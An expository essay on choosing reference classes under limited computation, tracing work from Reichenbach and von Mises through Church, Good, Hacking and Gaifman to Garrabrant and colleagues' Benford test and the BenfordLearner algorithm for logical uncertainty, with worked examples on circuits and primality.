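# Choosing the most specific reference class when computation is limited

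## Reference classes and the problem with exact computation

The reference class problem in probability theory is the problem of choosing a group of cases from which to judge a single case. An insurer estimating the chance that a certain driver will have an accident this year can look at all drivers, at drivers of the same age, or at drivers of the same age in the same town, and the accident rate may differ from group to group. Each group is a reference class, a set of cases whose known frequency of some outcome is used to judge one member. The usual advice is to take the narrowest class available, because it uses the most of what one knows about the case.

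The advice to use the narrowest reference class has a problem when the case is a deterministic computation, such as a particular neural network applied to a particular input. That class contains only the computation itself, so finding the frequency in it means running it. The answer, 0 or 1, is always right, but it doesn't help somebody who lacks the computing power to run the computation or wants more than its result. Philosophers and logicians, and later complexity theorists and researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend), have therefore tried to replace that class with the narrowest one that can be used with the available computation. Their proposals date from 1940 to 2026.

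### From a class to a single case

Philosophers call the step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one member *direct inference*. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives an example. If 5% of dogs have fleas, and Flint is the neighbour's dog, one may conclude that Flint has fleas with probability 0.05. More generally, let freq(T|R) be the share of the members of a class R that also belong to a target class T. If c belongs to R, and freq(T|R) = r, that is a reason to give probability r to the claim that c belongs to T. The reason is defeasible, meaning that further information can cancel it. Flint is a dachshund, so if the rate among dachshunds differs from 5%, that rate replaces the rate for dogs. This follows from the specificity rule, which says that information about a narrower class overrides information about a wider one.

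The choice of reference class can change a prediction greatly. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, imagines a man called Jones who has caught the malaria parasite. Suppose that 90% of infected people fall ill. Jones also carries one copy of the sickle-cell gene, which protects against malaria, and only 5% of infected carriers fall ill. Jones belongs to both groups, but his predicted probability of illness is 0.9 based on the wider group and 0.05 based on the narrower one.

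The best-known form of the rule comes from Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that every probability is ultimately a frequency. *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'* (Fetzer, 1977) quotes his rule for a single case, which is to consider "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For a man of 21 with tuberculosis, that means people of 21 with tuberculosis. One may ignore a class that makes no difference, such as people who share the man's initials. Reichenbach justified the rule by arguing that it leads to more correct predictions. Suppose an event happens in half the cases in a class, and the class splits into two equal parts, one where the event happens in a quarter of the cases and one where it happens in three quarters. A gambler who always bets on the event wins 50% of the time. A gambler who bets against it in the part where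 it is rare, and on it in the other part, wins 75% of the time.

Reichenbach's rule includes a practical limit on data, because the class must have reliable statistics, and this requirement matters as much as narrowness. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, describe an insurer who wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If everyone in the class must be identical to Alice in every way, the class is empty. So the insurer has to include people who differ from her, and there are many ways to do that.

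Sometimes the data give out before any single class wins. Roth and Tolbert retell a story about a rodeo with 1000 people in the audience, of whom only ten paid. Ten of the audience are boy scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout. The probability that Alfred sneaked in is 0.99 if one goes by the whole audience, 0.1 if one goes by the scouts and about 0.33 if one goes by the Canadians, and neither scouts nor Canadians are the narrower class. In such cases Reichenbach's advice was to draw no conclusion and collect more data about the overlap. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, is less strict, and combines the two frequencies r₁ and r₂ into the estimate

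r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

If 60% of people in south-facing flats own a car, and 40% of people on the third floor do, the estimated probability that a resident of a south-facing flat on the third floor owns a car is 0.5.

The narrowest class is the *singleton class*, which contains only the case at hand. Its frequency is always 0 or 1, because Flint either has fleas or does not. If narrower classes always overrode wider ones, the singleton would override every other class and, as Thorn puts it, "all interesting instances of direct inference would be defeated". The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided this by stating every frequency as an interval and letting a narrower class override a wider one only if the wider class's interval does not fit inside the narrower class's interval. Suppose that 25% of Californians have a university degree, and that for southern Californians one knows only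 that the figure lies between 10% and 40%. The 25% figure still applies to a southern Californian, because it falls within that range. For the class containing only Flint, one knows only that the frequency lies somewhere from 0 to 1. Every other interval fits inside that one, so the singleton never overrides a wider class.

Fetzer thought that one-member classes posed a deeper problem for Reichenbach. On a misty morning in March 1976, Fetzer's red 1970 Audi would not start, half an hour after he had drunk a cup of coffee. If this event is described in enough detail, it is the only one of its kind in history. But then nobody can gather statistics on it or use frequencies to find out whether the damp mattered and the coffee did not. Fetzer took this as an objection to the whole frequency theory. For the specificity rule, however, the lack of statistics is useful because it excludes the one-member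 class.

### When the case is a computation

The singleton class becomes usable again when the computation is deterministic. The same program always returns the same output on the same input, so one run gives complete and reliable statistics for the class, and Kyburg's interval shrinks from [0, 1] to a single point. Anyone can also rerun the program with one bit of the input changed to see whether the output changes, whereas Fetzer could not replay the misty morning without the coffee.

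Nothing in Reichenbach's wording now stops us from narrowing the reference class until the probability is 0 or 1 in every case. Reichenbach did not think that narrowing had to end there for physical events, because quantum mechanics suggested otherwise, but for a deterministic program it has to. Applying the rule then means running the whole computation that one wanted to predict and reporting the result, so the rule is trivial and saves no work as a method of prediction.

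A small example makes the choice of classes concrete. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, draw a boolean circuit, that is, a fixed arrangement of logic gates, which takes three bits and returns one. It returns 1 on the inputs 100 and 001, and 0 on the other six. Put differently, it returns 1 when the second bit is 0 and the first and third bits differ. Suppose that somebody has to judge the output on 100. The possible classes include these:

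| Class containing the input 100 | Members | Members with output 1 | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| all inputs | all eight | 2 | 1/4 |
| first bit is 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 1 | 1/4 |
| second bit is 0 | 000, 001, 100, 101 | 2 | 1/2 |
| first bit is 1, second bit is 0 | 100, 101 | 1 | 1/2 |
| the singleton | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Reading the first bit alone leaves the estimate at 1/4, so the bit is irrelevant by Reichenbach's test. Reading the second bit doubles the estimate to 1/2, and then reading the first bit still changes nothing. The third bit also makes no difference, whether it is read alone or after the second. Yet all three bits together raise the estimate to 1. A careful person who tried one property at a time and discarded any that made no difference would discard the first and third bits and stop at 1/2. The answer also depends on whether those two bits differ, and neither bit alone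 carries any information about that.

Thorn's formula for overlapping classes does not help this person either. Given frequencies of 1/4 for "first bit is 1" and 1/2 for "second bit is 0", it yields 1/4 for the overlap, where the true frequency is 1/2. Thorn meant the formula for people with no data on the overlap, so this error hardly refutes it. But someone with a circuit can get that data by running it, and here two runs are enough.

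The input 110 is easier. Its second bit is 1, and the circuit returns 0 on all four inputs with that property (010, 011, 110 and 111), so this one bit gives the exact answer without evaluating the rest of the circuit. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed looking for classes like this, the broadest class that no further division would improve. His proposal works well for 110, but confirming that a class qualifies requires ruling out every possible way of dividing it, which, as Roth and Tolbert point out, nobody can do with finite data and computation. Although the check is easy for a circuit with three inputs, it is infeasible for a large network.

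The table leaves out the computation needed to find its frequencies. Brute force takes eight runs for the class of all inputs, four for "second bit is 0" and one for the singleton. The narrowest class then takes the least computation, so there is no reason to use a wider one. Wider classes are useful only when there is another way to find their frequencies, such as records of earlier runs, a random sample, or an examination of how the circuit works, which might show that a 1 in the second place forces the output to 0. The *budget* is the computing time or number of operations allowed for an estimate. A *feasible class* is one for which deciding whether the case belongs to it and estimating its frequency both fit within the budget.

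### One input and many inputs

The circuit returns 1 on the input 100, and its average output over all inputs is 2/8. Computing the first value exactly takes a single run. Computing the average exactly takes an exhaustive sum, with one run for each possible input. That means eight runs here and 2ⁿ for a circuit with n input bits, so each additional bit doubles the number of runs. Christiano and colleagues also estimate the average gate by gate, without running the circuit on any input, and get 30/64.

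The two questions are related, since the frequency in any reference class is an average over its members. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the questions have the same answer for somebody who does not know the input, because the expected output on an unknown input is the average output. Christiano and colleagues treat the two problems as essentially equivalent for the kind of estimator they have in mind. The answers differ once the input is known to be 100, since the average is still 1/4 but the output is 1.

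A forward pass, which evaluates a network on one input, takes little computation. If we have the input and want only the network's output on it, running the network is the right thing to do, and no theory of reference classes will improve on it.

Other computations take too long. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who wants to know which of two programs will do better on a particular dataset, when one program's running time grows as n² and the other's as n log n. The person wants to avoid running both programs, so an estimate is useful only if it comes before they have been run.

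There are also inputs that nobody can produce. A developer may want to know how a network will respond to next year's news, or to a message that contains the prime factors of a huge number nobody has factored. A forward pass would take little compute, but the developer has only a description of the input, and that description picks out a class of inputs.

Averages can be hard to compute exactly because there are too many cases to check. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. Checking exhaustively whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros could take 2²⁵⁶ runs, a number with 78 digits. Random sampling works well for common outcomes but badly for very rare ones. Christiano and colleagues estimate that it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to distinguish an outcome of probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of probability 2⁻⁵¹².

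Finally, running a circuit gives its output without explaining it. Suppose a run on 110 gives 0. Someone who sees that a 1 in the second place forces a 0 knows why, and also knows the output on three other inputs. Christiano and colleagues want estimates that come from a circuit's structure partly for this reason, though they admit that they cannot yet make the distinction precise. Hempel drew a similar distinction for ordinary events, between how firmly to believe that Jones stayed healthy and what made it likely that he would. Once a doctor has examined Jones, the belief may be certain, even though the best explanation still gives his good health a probability of only 0.95. It is less clear whether a complete run, with every step written out, would count as a very long explanation.

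### Uncertainty about what already follows

Someone who has the circuit diagram and the input 100 has all the information needed to determine the output, but may be uncertain about it until they work through the gates. *Logical uncertainty* is this kind of uncertainty, about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet worked out.

In the example of Alfred at the rodeo, the counts are enough to show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one person who paid is both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both. Roth and Tolbert use the story to illustrate a lack of data about the narrowest class, and the three candidate probabilities of 0.99, 0.1 and 0.33 all look like reasonable responses to that lack. But anybody who settled on 0.1 could have found the answer with one more line of arithmetic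 and no further evidence.

Ordinary probability theory does not describe a person in this position. Garrabrant and colleagues set out the difficulty for probabilities assigned to the sentences of a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. An assignment is *coherent* if it gives every theorem probability 1 and if, for any two sentences that provably exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The sentence "the circuit returns 1 on the input 100" is a theorem, because one can prove it by writing down the value of each gate in order until the last gate shows 1. Its probability must therefore be 1, so the estimates of 1/4 and 1/2 in the table are both incoherent. The same applies to any program that eventually stops, since a record of its steps proves its output even if the record is too long for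 anyone to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent assignment, which no program can compute, as the state of knowledge of a reasoner who has thought forever.

Philosophers call the idealisation behind this *logical omniscience*, the assumption that whoever knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Some classic work on reference classes makes it too. Hempel judges an explanation against the set of sentences that people accept at a given time, and assumes for simplicity that the set contains all of its own logical consequences. If we add a description of the circuit and the input 100 to such a set, it must also contain the output. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the idealisation with Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows which button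 presses lead to which pictures on the screen in a given game. Real reasoners are smaller than the world they reason about, and the paper lists logical uncertainty among the open problems in describing them.

Garrabrant and colleagues find it too weak to require only that a program's probabilities become coherent eventually, as it gets more and more time. A program could meet this requirement by assigning any probability to "the circuit returns 1 on the input 100" until it ran the circuit, and then switching to 1. Its estimates would be useless before the run, which is when people need them. We therefore also need a standard for the probabilities assigned before the run. Whoever proposes one has to explain why 1/2 is a better estimate than 0.9 for a person who has read only the second bit of 100, even though 0.9 is closer to the truth.

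## Early proposals for limiting classes by computation, 1940 to 2004

The first people to limit reference classes by what someone can compute were trying to define randomness. In 1919, Richard von Mises proposed that probability theory should study what he called *collectives*. A collective is an infinite sequence of trials, such as coin tosses, that meets two conditions. First, the share of heads among the first N tosses must approach some limit p as N grows. Second, the share must approach the same p in every infinite subsequence picked out by a selection rule. The rule can use a toss's position and the outcomes of earlier tosses to decide whether to include it, but not the toss's own outcome.

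In *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen give the sequence 101010… as an example that fails the second condition. The share of 1s approaches 1/2, but a rule that keeps every other toss, starting with the first, selects only 1s, so a gambler who bet only on those tosses would always win. Von Mises took it as a fact of experience that no such system beats a real casino, whether the gambler bets on every seventh toss or waits for four tails in a row.

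Each selection rule defines a reference class of tosses, such as those that come right after four tails. In a collective, heads has the same frequency in all these classes, so a gambler gains nothing by moving to a narrower one.

### Rules that pick exactly the successes

For any sequence of tosses, some mathematical function has the value 1 at the position of each head and 0 at the position of each tail. A rule that keeps a toss whenever this function has the value 1 obeys von Mises's restriction, because it uses only the toss's position, yet it keeps exactly the heads. So if "every selection rule" includes every function, no sequence with p strictly between 0 and 1 is a collective.

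This is another form of the singleton problem, since unlimited freedom to narrow the class again leaves only the probabilities 0 and 1. The logician Alonzo Church credits the objection to several earlier writers, including Reichenbach.

Reichenbach, the mathematician Arthur Copeland and the philosopher Karl Popper each suggested admitting only rules that look for a fixed pattern in the last few outcomes. Von Mises was not satisfied, because a simple program can produce sequences that pass this test. For example, it can write out the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, …). Every pattern of a given length turns up equally often in the long run, even though counting is enough to predict each digit. Seiller and Simonsen (2020), in *Agafonov's Proof of Agafonov's Theorem*, trace a later result that strengthens the point. If a sequence has equally frequent patterns, so do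 the digits selected from it by any rule that a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed amount of memory) can carry out.

Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Vienna, found a more general solution in the 1930s. For any countable list of selection rules (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and any p between 0 and 1, there are sequences that meet both of von Mises's conditions. Wald's construction is easy to follow when the list contains a single rule, say "keep the toss after each 1". Sort the tosses, as they come, into those that the rule keeps and those that it skips, and let the outcomes within each group alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. The result is

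1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …

Half of the tosses are 1s, and so are half of the tosses that follow a 1. Somebody who can remember only the last outcome therefore cannot predict more than half of the tosses correctly. But each outcome is the opposite of the one two places earlier, so somebody who remembers two outcomes can predict every toss from the third onwards. Just because they remember different amounts, the first observer gives the next toss a probability of 1/2 of being a 1, and the second gives it a probability of 0 or 1.

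In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence* (1940), Church proposed allowing only computable rules, for which some program can work out whether to keep each toss. He argued that neither a roulette player nor a scientist making predictions can use a system that exists as a mathematical function but that nobody can calculate. There are only countably many programs, so Wald's theorem guarantees that random sequences in this sense exist.

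Church's repair saves von Mises's definition, but it doesn't help predict a deterministic program. As Church notes, a computable sequence can never be random under this definition. If a program returns 0 or 1 on each of the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, a selection rule can run the program on each input and keep those for which the output is 1. That rule is computable, so the definition admits it, and the exact run is again among the permitted classes. Excluding it requires a tighter limit. At the end of the paper, Church suggested admitting only primitive recursive rules, roughly those whose programs fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. A program outside this class can then construct a sequence that is random for every rule inside it.

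Later theorists limited the running time. Buss, Cenzer and Remmel, in *Sub-computable Bounded Randomness*, describe a version by Wilber that considers polynomial-time predictors, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Wilber constructed a set of numbers for which every such predictor of membership is right exactly half the time in the long run, although a slower, deterministic program decides membership with certainty in exponential time.

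Other definitions let the gambler vary the stakes. In *Resource-bounded balanced genericity, stochasticity and weak randomness* (1996), Ambos-Spies, Mayordomo and colleagues proved that this is stricter than the time-limited form of Church's test. *Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026) still uses the stricter kind of test, calling a sequence random if no polynomial-time betting strategy can make unlimited gains on it.

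### Probabilities that change through thinking

Selection rules apply to long sequences of trials, but the statistician I. J. Good was interested in the probability of a single statement while somebody is still thinking about it. He called this an *evolving* probability in the 1960s and a *dynamic* probability in *Dynamic probability, computer chess, and the measurement of knowledge* (1977). It can change through reasoning or calculation, without any new observation.

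One of Good's examples is a distant digit of π. Before anybody has calculated the millionth digit, 1/10 is a sensible probability for its being a 7, even though the definition of π determines the digit. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from a given position, but no player can search all the continuations. If White is a knight ahead, a player who counts the pieces thinks a White win very likely. If the player then looks three moves further and finds that Black can force checkmate, the probability falls to zero, although the position has not changed.

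Good's idea conflicts with the usual argument that a person's probabilities should be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. If they don't, a bookmaker can offer the person a set of bets that the person considers individually fair but that together lose money whatever happens. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of personal probability rests on coherence, noted in 1967 that a coherent person who bets on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether a theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox.

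In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people can know one fact, know that it implies another, and still not know the other, because they have never put the two together. He therefore made coherence depend on what a person actually knows. A statement must have probability 1 only if the person knows it is true, rather than whenever it follows from something they know. The probability that either of two statements is true must equal the sum of their probabilities only if the person knows that the statements exclude each other.

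The circuit that returns 1 on the input 100 shows how this changes the betting argument. Suppose someone who has read only the second bit sells, for 50 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if the output is 1. The seller is certain to lose 50 pence. But a bookmaker can exploit this only by working through the gates, and then wins by knowing more than the seller, like someone who bets on a race already knowing the result. On Hacking's view the seller has made no mistake in reasoning, though the same price would be irrational once the seller had worked through the gates too.

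Hacking's standard explains why uncertainty about the circuit is permissible, but it is too weak to determine how uncertain to be. Before the run, it allows a probability of 0.9 as well as 1/2. It also places few constraints on someone who deduces nothing, because it only requires people to respect the deductions they have made.

### Gaifman's limited sets of sentences

What a person has deduced is an accident of biography, and hard to reason about in general. The logician Haim Gaifman replaced it with something more definite in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). In outline, the reasoner considers only a limited set P of sentences, and a sentence counts as proved only if it has a proof whose every line belongs to P. The laws of probability then apply with "provable" in this restricted sense:

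- If P contains a proof of A, then Pr(A) = 1.
- If P contains a proof that A and B exclude each other, then Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B).

A proof constrains the probabilities over P only if every line of it is in P. If P lacks some lines of the gate-by-gate proof of the circuit's output on 100, and contains no other proof of that output, then a probability of 1/2 is coherent over P.

To see what happens as P grows, let n = 2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Let A be the sentence "n is prime" and D the sentence "193,707,721 divides n". Suppose P at first contains only A, D, their combinations with "and", "or" and "not", and the elementary logic that connects them. A reasoner may then set Pr(A) = 0.7 and Pr(D) = 0.4, because nothing in P connects being prime with having divisors.

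Adding the definition of a prime number and the few lines that apply it to n gives P a proof that A and D exclude each other, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of "A or D". But 0.7 and 0.4 add up to 1.1, so at least one has to fall. The long division comes out exactly, at 761,838,257,287, so once P also includes its lines, Pr(D) must be 1 and Pr(A) must be 0.

Enlarging P can only add constraints, so coherent probabilities may become incoherent, but not the reverse. If P includes every sentence, all proofs count and the reasoner must be fully coherent, like the reasoner of Garrabrant and colleagues after thinking forever. Gaifman's proposal describes the stages between knowing no consequences and knowing all of them, which Hacking had left to depend on each person's history.

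However, coherence over P rarely determines a single probability. Once the definition of a prime is included, a probability of 0.7 for A is acceptable if D gets 0.3 or less, but so is 0.01 for A. To choose between these values, the reasoner has to use frequencies, which require reference classes.

### Judging whether a large number is prime

Near a large number n, about one whole number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 2⁶⁷ − 1 the logarithm is about 46.4, so somebody who knows only the number's size should put the probability that it is prime at 1/46.4, or about 0.022. The last digit is 7, so n is odd. Half of all whole numbers are odd, and they include every prime except 2, so the frequency of primes among odd numbers of this size is double that, or 0.043.

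Trial division continues in the same way. One number in three is a multiple of 3, so once division by 3 has left a remainder, the estimate rises by a factor of 3/2. For a prime q the factor is q/(q − 1). After dividing by every prime up to a bound B that is much smaller than n, and finding no divisor, one gets approximately

Pr(n is prime) ≈ (1/ln n) × (product of q/(q − 1) over all primes q up to B).

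| What the reasoner has found out about n | Primes tried | Estimated probability that n is prime |
|---|---|---|
| its size | 0 | 0.022 |
| it is odd | 1 | 0.043 |
| no prime factor below 100 | 25 | 0.18 |
| no prime factor below 1,000 | 168 | 0.27 |
| no prime factor below 1 million | 78,498 | 0.53 |
| no prime factor below 100 million | 5,761,455 | 0.70 |
| 193,707,721 divides it | about 10.7 million | 0 |

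Each row uses a narrower class than the row above and needs a larger computational budget to establish that n belongs to it. The frequencies take almost no computation because they can be calculated from the formula without testing the members of the class. The classes are therefore feasible in the sense of the previous section.

Because n is not prime, the estimate also gets worse for a long time. More than five million divisions raise the probability that n is prime from 0.022 to 0.70, and it falls to 0 only when a divisor is found. The method is still sound, because about 70% of the numbers near n without a prime factor below 100 million are prime. Someone who bets on many such numbers will do better with the later estimates than with the earlier ones. More computation therefore improves the estimates over a class of cases, though it can make the estimate for a particular case worse.

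### Whether such probabilities are arbitrary

The obvious objection is that the table gives one statement seven different probabilities. A reasoner with a faster machine or a longer time limit gets further down the table, so the answer seems to depend on the available computation rather than on n.

The probability also depends on the method. Dividing n = 2⁶⁷ − 1 by the first 65 primes leaves the estimated probability that n is prime at about 0.22. The Lucas–Lehmer test, which applies to numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1, starts with 4 and repeatedly squares the result, subtracts 2 and takes the remainder on division by n. Here n is prime only if the remainder after 65 rounds is 0. It isn't, so somebody who knows the test assigns probability 0 after a comparable number of steps. A theorem can also change the estimate before any calculation on n. Every prime factor of n leaves the remainder 1 on division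 by 134, so n has no prime factor below 134, and a person who knows this can start at about 0.19.

Wald had considered admitting every selection rule definable in some fixed system of logic. Church objected that the choice of system was arbitrary. Computability avoids this problem because Church's definition and Turing's quite different one cover the same functions. According to *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019), von Mises had seen no canonical choice of rules. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) supports Church's choice of computable rules by arguing that they include almost all the rules anyone can think of, and that applying one computable rule after another gives a computable rule.

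This is a good defence of Church's definition, but it doesn't carry over to computation budgets. The set of functions computable in 65 steps depends on the machine, unlike the set of computable functions. Polynomial time restores some of this independence from the machine, because ordinary computers can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. But it doesn't fix a probability for a single number, because some very short program prints "not prime" when given n and runs almost instantly.

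According to Bienvenu and colleagues, Wald and von Mises thought that only finitely many selection rules can matter in any application, and that a mathematical theory has to cover only those that somebody might need. Good's reply goes further, because it makes the amount of computation depend on the stakes of the decision. Good distinguished ordinary rationality, which maximises expected benefit, from a second type that also takes into account the time and effort of thinking. If a wrong answer about n would cost £1, a few divisions are enough, but if n is to protect a bank's messages, the bank should run a decisive test. The amount of computation is then no more arbitrary than the stakes. Good's reply is limited, though not refuted, by the fact that deciding how long to think also takes thought. Somebody who tries to work out the ideal amount exactly faces the same question again, so in practice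 they have to settle it by a rule of thumb.

Gaifman regards subjective probabilities as shifting with context in any case. In Hempel's malaria example, Jones's probability of falling ill also depended on whether one knew about the sickle-cell gene, and few people would call it arbitrary for that reason. A probability relative to a computational budget is no more arbitrary than one relative to evidence, provided that whoever reports it also reports the budget. In 1993 the mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined a similar report, a paper that would give the probability that a famous conjecture is true and the price of finding out for certain. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) models fair bets on unproved mathematical statements and connects the model with Zeilberger's idea, but accepts that some subjectivity would remain.

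The comparison with evidence answers the complaint about machines and time limits, because once the budget and the method are given, 0.70 is the frequency of primes in a definite class, and anybody can check it on a sample. It answers the complaint about methods less well, since 0.22 and 0 came from similar amounts of work. Research on selection rules offers a test that Good, Hacking and Gaifman lack. An estimate passes if no rule within the same budget would beat it. The estimate of 0.22 fails for numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1, because the Lucas–Lehmer test beats it, but 1/2 passes for Wilber's set, because no polynomial-time predictor does better. The result still depends on the budget, but no longer on which methods a particular reasoner knows. The test needs a long sequence of questions, because on a single question the program that prints the right answer always wins. A time-limited test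 for sequences of logical sentences followed in 2015, and learning theorists have since used limited tests to judge predictors.

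## The Benford test and irreducible patterns, 2015

In 2015 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, several of them at the AI alignment organization Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a test for programs that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. Like the tests based on selection rules, it uses an infinite series of questions. The questions get harder much faster than the time limit grows, so a program cannot pass just by searching for proofs and reporting 0 or 1.

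MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), turns Good's example of a distant digit of π into such a series. A program gets 2ⁿ steps to state the probability that a certain digit is a 5, and the digit's position increases with n so quickly that the program can never calculate the digit in time. A good program's answers should approach 1/10 as n grows.

### The first digit of a number too large to compute

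The main example is Benford's law, which describes the first digits in many collections of numbers. The first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30.1% of the numbers start with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9. Powers of 3 provably follow the law. The number 3ᵐ starts with 1 when the fractional part of m·log₁₀3 is less than log₁₀2, or about 0.301. Berger and Hill (2019) explain in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* that these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 because log₁₀3 is irrational, so 30.1% of them are below 0.301.

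Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, take the sequence 3↑ⁿ3, where each additional arrow repeats the previous operation:

- 3↑3 is 3³, or 27.
- 3↑²3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑³3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, that contains 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

Every number in the sequence is a power of 3. Finding the first digit of 3ᵐ by the method above requires log₁₀3 to about as many decimal places as m has digits. For 3↑³3, the exponent m is a tower of 3s with only one 3 fewer. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know this number's first digit.

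The sentence "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" is either true or false for each n. But someone who has to answer quickly, and knows only that the number is a power of 3, has good reason to give the sentence a probability of log₁₀2, or about 0.301. A program passes the *Benford test* if it keeps to its time limit and its probabilities for these sentences approach log₁₀2 as n grows.

An earlier version of the test, in a series of posts called *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, used the Ackermann numbers, another very fast-growing sequence. That version needed an exception for when n is a power of 10, because the nth Ackermann number is then also a power of 10 and starts with 1. In those cases the right probability was 1, because a program could immediately recognise the narrower class.

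A program that prints 0.301 for every input also passes the Benford test. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore wanted a program that would find the right probability for any similar sequence without having the answer built in, which requires a definition of "similar".

### When a class has no better subclass

An estimate that matches the overall frequency can still be poor for a particular number. *A local Benford Law for a class of arithmetic sequences* (Cai, Hildebrand and Li, 2018) lists the first digits of the powers of 2, which begin 2, 4, 8, 1, 3, 6, 1, 2, 5, 1 and then repeat almost exactly. Of the first 50 powers, 15 start with 1, as Benford's law predicts. But these are the powers whose exponents end in 4, 7 or 0, so 0.301 is a poor estimate of the probability that 2⁴⁴ starts with 1. The pattern changes gradually as the exponents grow, though a power that starts with 1 is always followed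 by one that starts with 2 or 3.

To exclude such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues define an *irreducible pattern*. They number all the sentences of set theory, and call a set S of these numbers an irreducible pattern with probability p if it meets three conditions. First, the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, prove or refute every sentence in S. Second, some program can tell within a time limit T(N) whether the number N belongs to S. Third, there is a constant c such that

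|r(m, W) − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m

for every program W and every m of at least 3. Here W picks out some of the sentences in S, again within the time limit, and r(m, W) is the share of true sentences among the first m that it picks. K(W) is the length of W in bits. The condition applies only if W picks at least m sentences.

The program W acts as a selection rule in Church's definition of randomness, but with a time limit, and the formula also sets how fast the frequency must settle down. The factor 1/√m is the usual rate for random tosses. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.301, the share of heads typically differs from 0.301 by about 0.046 after 100 tosses and by about 0.0046 after 10,000. Larger deviations occur occasionally as the tosses continue. The *law of the iterated logarithm*, a theorem about long runs of tosses, shows that the factor √(log log m) allows for these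 deviations and that no bound that shrinks faster would.

The table gives the bound for programs of two lengths, using natural logarithms and, for illustration, c = 0.1.

| Cases m | √(log log m) / √m | Bound for a 20-bit program | Bound for a 200-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.124 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0149 | 0.030 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 | 0.032 |

A bound of 2.5 has no effect, because two frequencies cannot differ by more than 1. The long program therefore needs many more cases than the short one before its subclass counts as evidence against p.

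This allowance is needed because long programs can pick out true sentences by accident. For instance, a program can contain a list of 100 sentences that happen to be true, so the frequency of true sentences among those it selects is 1. If the truth values behave like tosses with probability 0.301, such a list takes roughly 290 bits. With c = 0.1 the bound is then about 3.6, so the list does not violate it. Without the factor K(W), such lists would disqualify even a real coin. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a real coin passes with probability 1 when the factor is included, because as program length increases, the chance that a given program breaks the bound falls faster than the number of programs rises.

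The definition also settles some conflicts between overlapping classes. Suppose a sentence belongs to two irreducible patterns, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and that their overlap is infinite. A program can recognise the overlap within the time limit, so the condition on the first pattern requires the frequency there to approach p₁, and the condition on the second requires it to approach p₂. Hence p₁ = p₂, whereas the classes of scouts and Canadians at the rodeo could give Alfred two different probabilities.

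### BenfordLearner as a contest

Garrabrant's algorithm for finding these probabilities has the name BenfordLearner in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. One can picture it as a contest between a defender, who supports a proposed probability with a reference class, and a challenger, who tries to refute it with a narrower class. For the sentence with number N, it works as follows:

1. The algorithm considers each probability P = 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 in turn.
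2. The challenger chooses a class by picking a program Y of fewer than log N bits that accepts N within the time limit T(N).
3. The defender sees Y and replies with another class, given by a program X that meets the same conditions.
4. The algorithm goes through the sentences that belong to both classes, in order, and runs a theorem prover on each for T(N) steps. It stops at the first sentence that the prover cannot settle. Let Q be the number of sentences settled by then, and F the share of them that are true.
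5. The score is the larger of K(X) and |F − P|·√Q / (K(Y)·√(log log Q)).

The defender minimizes the score and the challenger maximizes it. For each P, the algorithm tries every pair of programs to find the score under the best play. It returns the P with the lowest score, or the smallest such P if there is a tie.

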